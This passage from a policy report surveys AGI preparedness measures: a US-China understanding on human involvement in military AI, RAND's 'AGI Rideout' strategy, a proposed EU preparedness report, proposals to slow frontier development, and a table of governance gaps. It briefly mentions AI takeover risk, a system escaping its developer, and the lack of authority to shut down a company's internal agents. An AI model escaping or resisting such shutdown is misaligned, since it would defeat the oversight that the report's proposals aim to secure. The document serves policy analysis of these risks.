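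After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement doesn't cover smaller operations, and a person who approves an AI system's plan in ten seconds would arguably be "involved". Neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

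The two countries also remain rivals. Two days before the summit began, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The dialogue would matter most if AGI came early, because each government would have to guess what the other was building.

### The AGI Rideout strategy

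In nuclear strategy, a force that can "ride out" an attack survives it and can still strike back, which discourages an enemy from attacking first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by RAND, applies lessons from the Cold War to the race for AGI. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that neither country feels it has to act before the other gains a decisive lead. The strategy is not a plan for winning the race or slowing it down.

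In the earlier example, sabotage had a 50% chance of success, and a government would attack once its rival had a 20% chance of gaining a decisive lead. If American data centres were protected well enough to reduce sabotage's chance of success to 20%, China's threshold for attacking would rise to 50%. If American countermeasures halved the harm that a Chinese lead could do, the American threshold would rise from 20% to 40%.

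The nuclear comparison is weakest where the strategy relies on countermeasures. Cold War planners knew roughly what a nuclear missile could do, so they could calculate how many submarines or underground silos would survive an attack. Nobody can do the same calculation for weapons that an AGI has yet to design, so spending on countermeasures has no obvious limit. China might see heavily protected American data centres as preparation for a race to AGI, whatever the American government said about them. The strategy would also do little about a system that escaped its developer.

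If AGI came late or never, protection against theft and sabotage would still be useful, since spies and criminals already attack AI companies, but countermeasures against speculative weapons could be a waste of money.

### A European preparedness report

Negele and colleagues want the president of the European Commission to order an AGI Preparedness Report, modelled on the European competitiveness report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. A politically powerful and technically credible person would lead a team of experts, finish within months and present the results to the heads of EU governments. The report would cover economic benefits and sovereignty, preparation for job losses and new security threats, and international rules. It would also identify which AI capabilities Europe can buy from partners and which it has to control itself.

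Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with about 75% in the United States. Its models are six to twelve months behind American and Chinese ones. Several Commission departments and 27 national governments share responsibility for AI policy, while defence and intelligence remain mostly national responsibilities. These institutions could use a single report to see where their plans conflict.

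A report on AGI could not make governments act. Draghi's report called for extra investment of at least €750 billion a year, but governments still had to decide whether to find the money. If AGI came in the early 2030s, a year of writing and two years of negotiation could use up much of the time available to prepare. A report with "AGI" in its title might also lead governments to subsidise a few large European companies in the name of sovereignty, leaving less money for hospitals and small businesses that need better security now. Negele and colleagues accept that premature investment could be very costly.

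The report would be cheap, and parts of it would be useful even if AGI were never built. The Commission could reduce the risk of delay by starting emergency planning and testing while the experts were still writing it.

### Pacing the frontier

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His essay proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and called for companies to coordinate and countries to cooperate. Altman and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, backed a slowdown, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*.

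Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and previously led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, argues for preparing now in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). He thinks AI could soon automate AI research, and that developers should slow down until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later if they need to. His own estimate is that the chance of an AI takeover is about even if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

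A slowdown needs some measure of speed. In November OpenAI proposed using perplexity during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, as Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports. Perplexity shows how uncertain a model is about the next word. If it gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is

(1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n).

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Companies could agree, for example, to lower perplexity by no more than a certain percentage each year.

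The figures would be comparable only if every company used the same text, divided it into words in the same way and kept it out of its training data. A more basic problem is that a model can become more capable without further pretraining. For example, a different harness greatly improved GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 but left its perplexity unchanged. Evaluators working inside a company could look for other kinds of progress. OpenAI has begun to let some evaluators in, though Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, calls them only "somewhat embedded".

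Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, calls a slowdown "unilateral disarmament". If American companies were six months ahead and halved their pace while Chinese companies continued at full speed, the lead would disappear in a year. This is a serious objection to the United States slowing down without China, and a joint slowdown would be hard to trust because verification is weak.

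The objection holds only if speed protects the leader's lead. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing American models. If it is, faster American progress would also give China better models, and stronger security would protect the lead more than speed would.

Pacing could help or harm competition. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would let smaller companies catch up, while requiring every company to buy an expensive licence would protect the leaders. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create a "moat" around their business.

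A slowdown would be most valuable if AGI were close and safeguards were not ready. If AGI were decades away, a slowdown would bring much less benefit while delaying medical research and better tools for repairing software.

### The gaps

Some gaps in these preparations are documented in published sources. Others are inferences from comparing the measures.

| Gap | Basis | When it matters most |
|---|---|---|
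| No robust US contingency plans for more capable systems, as of January 2026 | Documented: Federation of American Scientists | Early AGI |
| No compulsory independent investigation of incidents in the EU | Documented: GovAI | Already |
| No way to enforce the White House accord | Documented: Baker Botts | Early AGI |
| British defences growing more slowly than the threat | Documented: techUK | Already |
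| European AI policy split among many institutions | Documented: Negele and colleagues | Early AGI |
| Unclear who could order a company to stop its internal agents | Inferred | Early AGI |
| A US-China hotline that depends on companies reporting promptly | Inferred | Already |
| Benefits designed for short periods of unemployment | Inferred | Early AGI, or rapid job losses without it |

The lack of authority to stop a company's agents may be the cheapest gap to close. The EU can withdraw a model from the market, but that would not necessarily stop copies running on the developer's own servers. A legislature could name one official who can order a temporary shutdown, require a court to review the order within days, and make companies practise carrying it out. These measures would cost little if AGI never came, but a mistaken order could interrupt services that hospitals and businesses rely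 on.

Any binding American rule would have to get past a president who rejects AI regulation. After the November elections, Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 250 of the 435 in the House of Representatives, according to Wiblin. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat voted to override, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin, who favours stronger rules, sees signs that mandatory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and "kill switches" might get that many votes, but he expects a strong standalone AI law to be much harder to pass.
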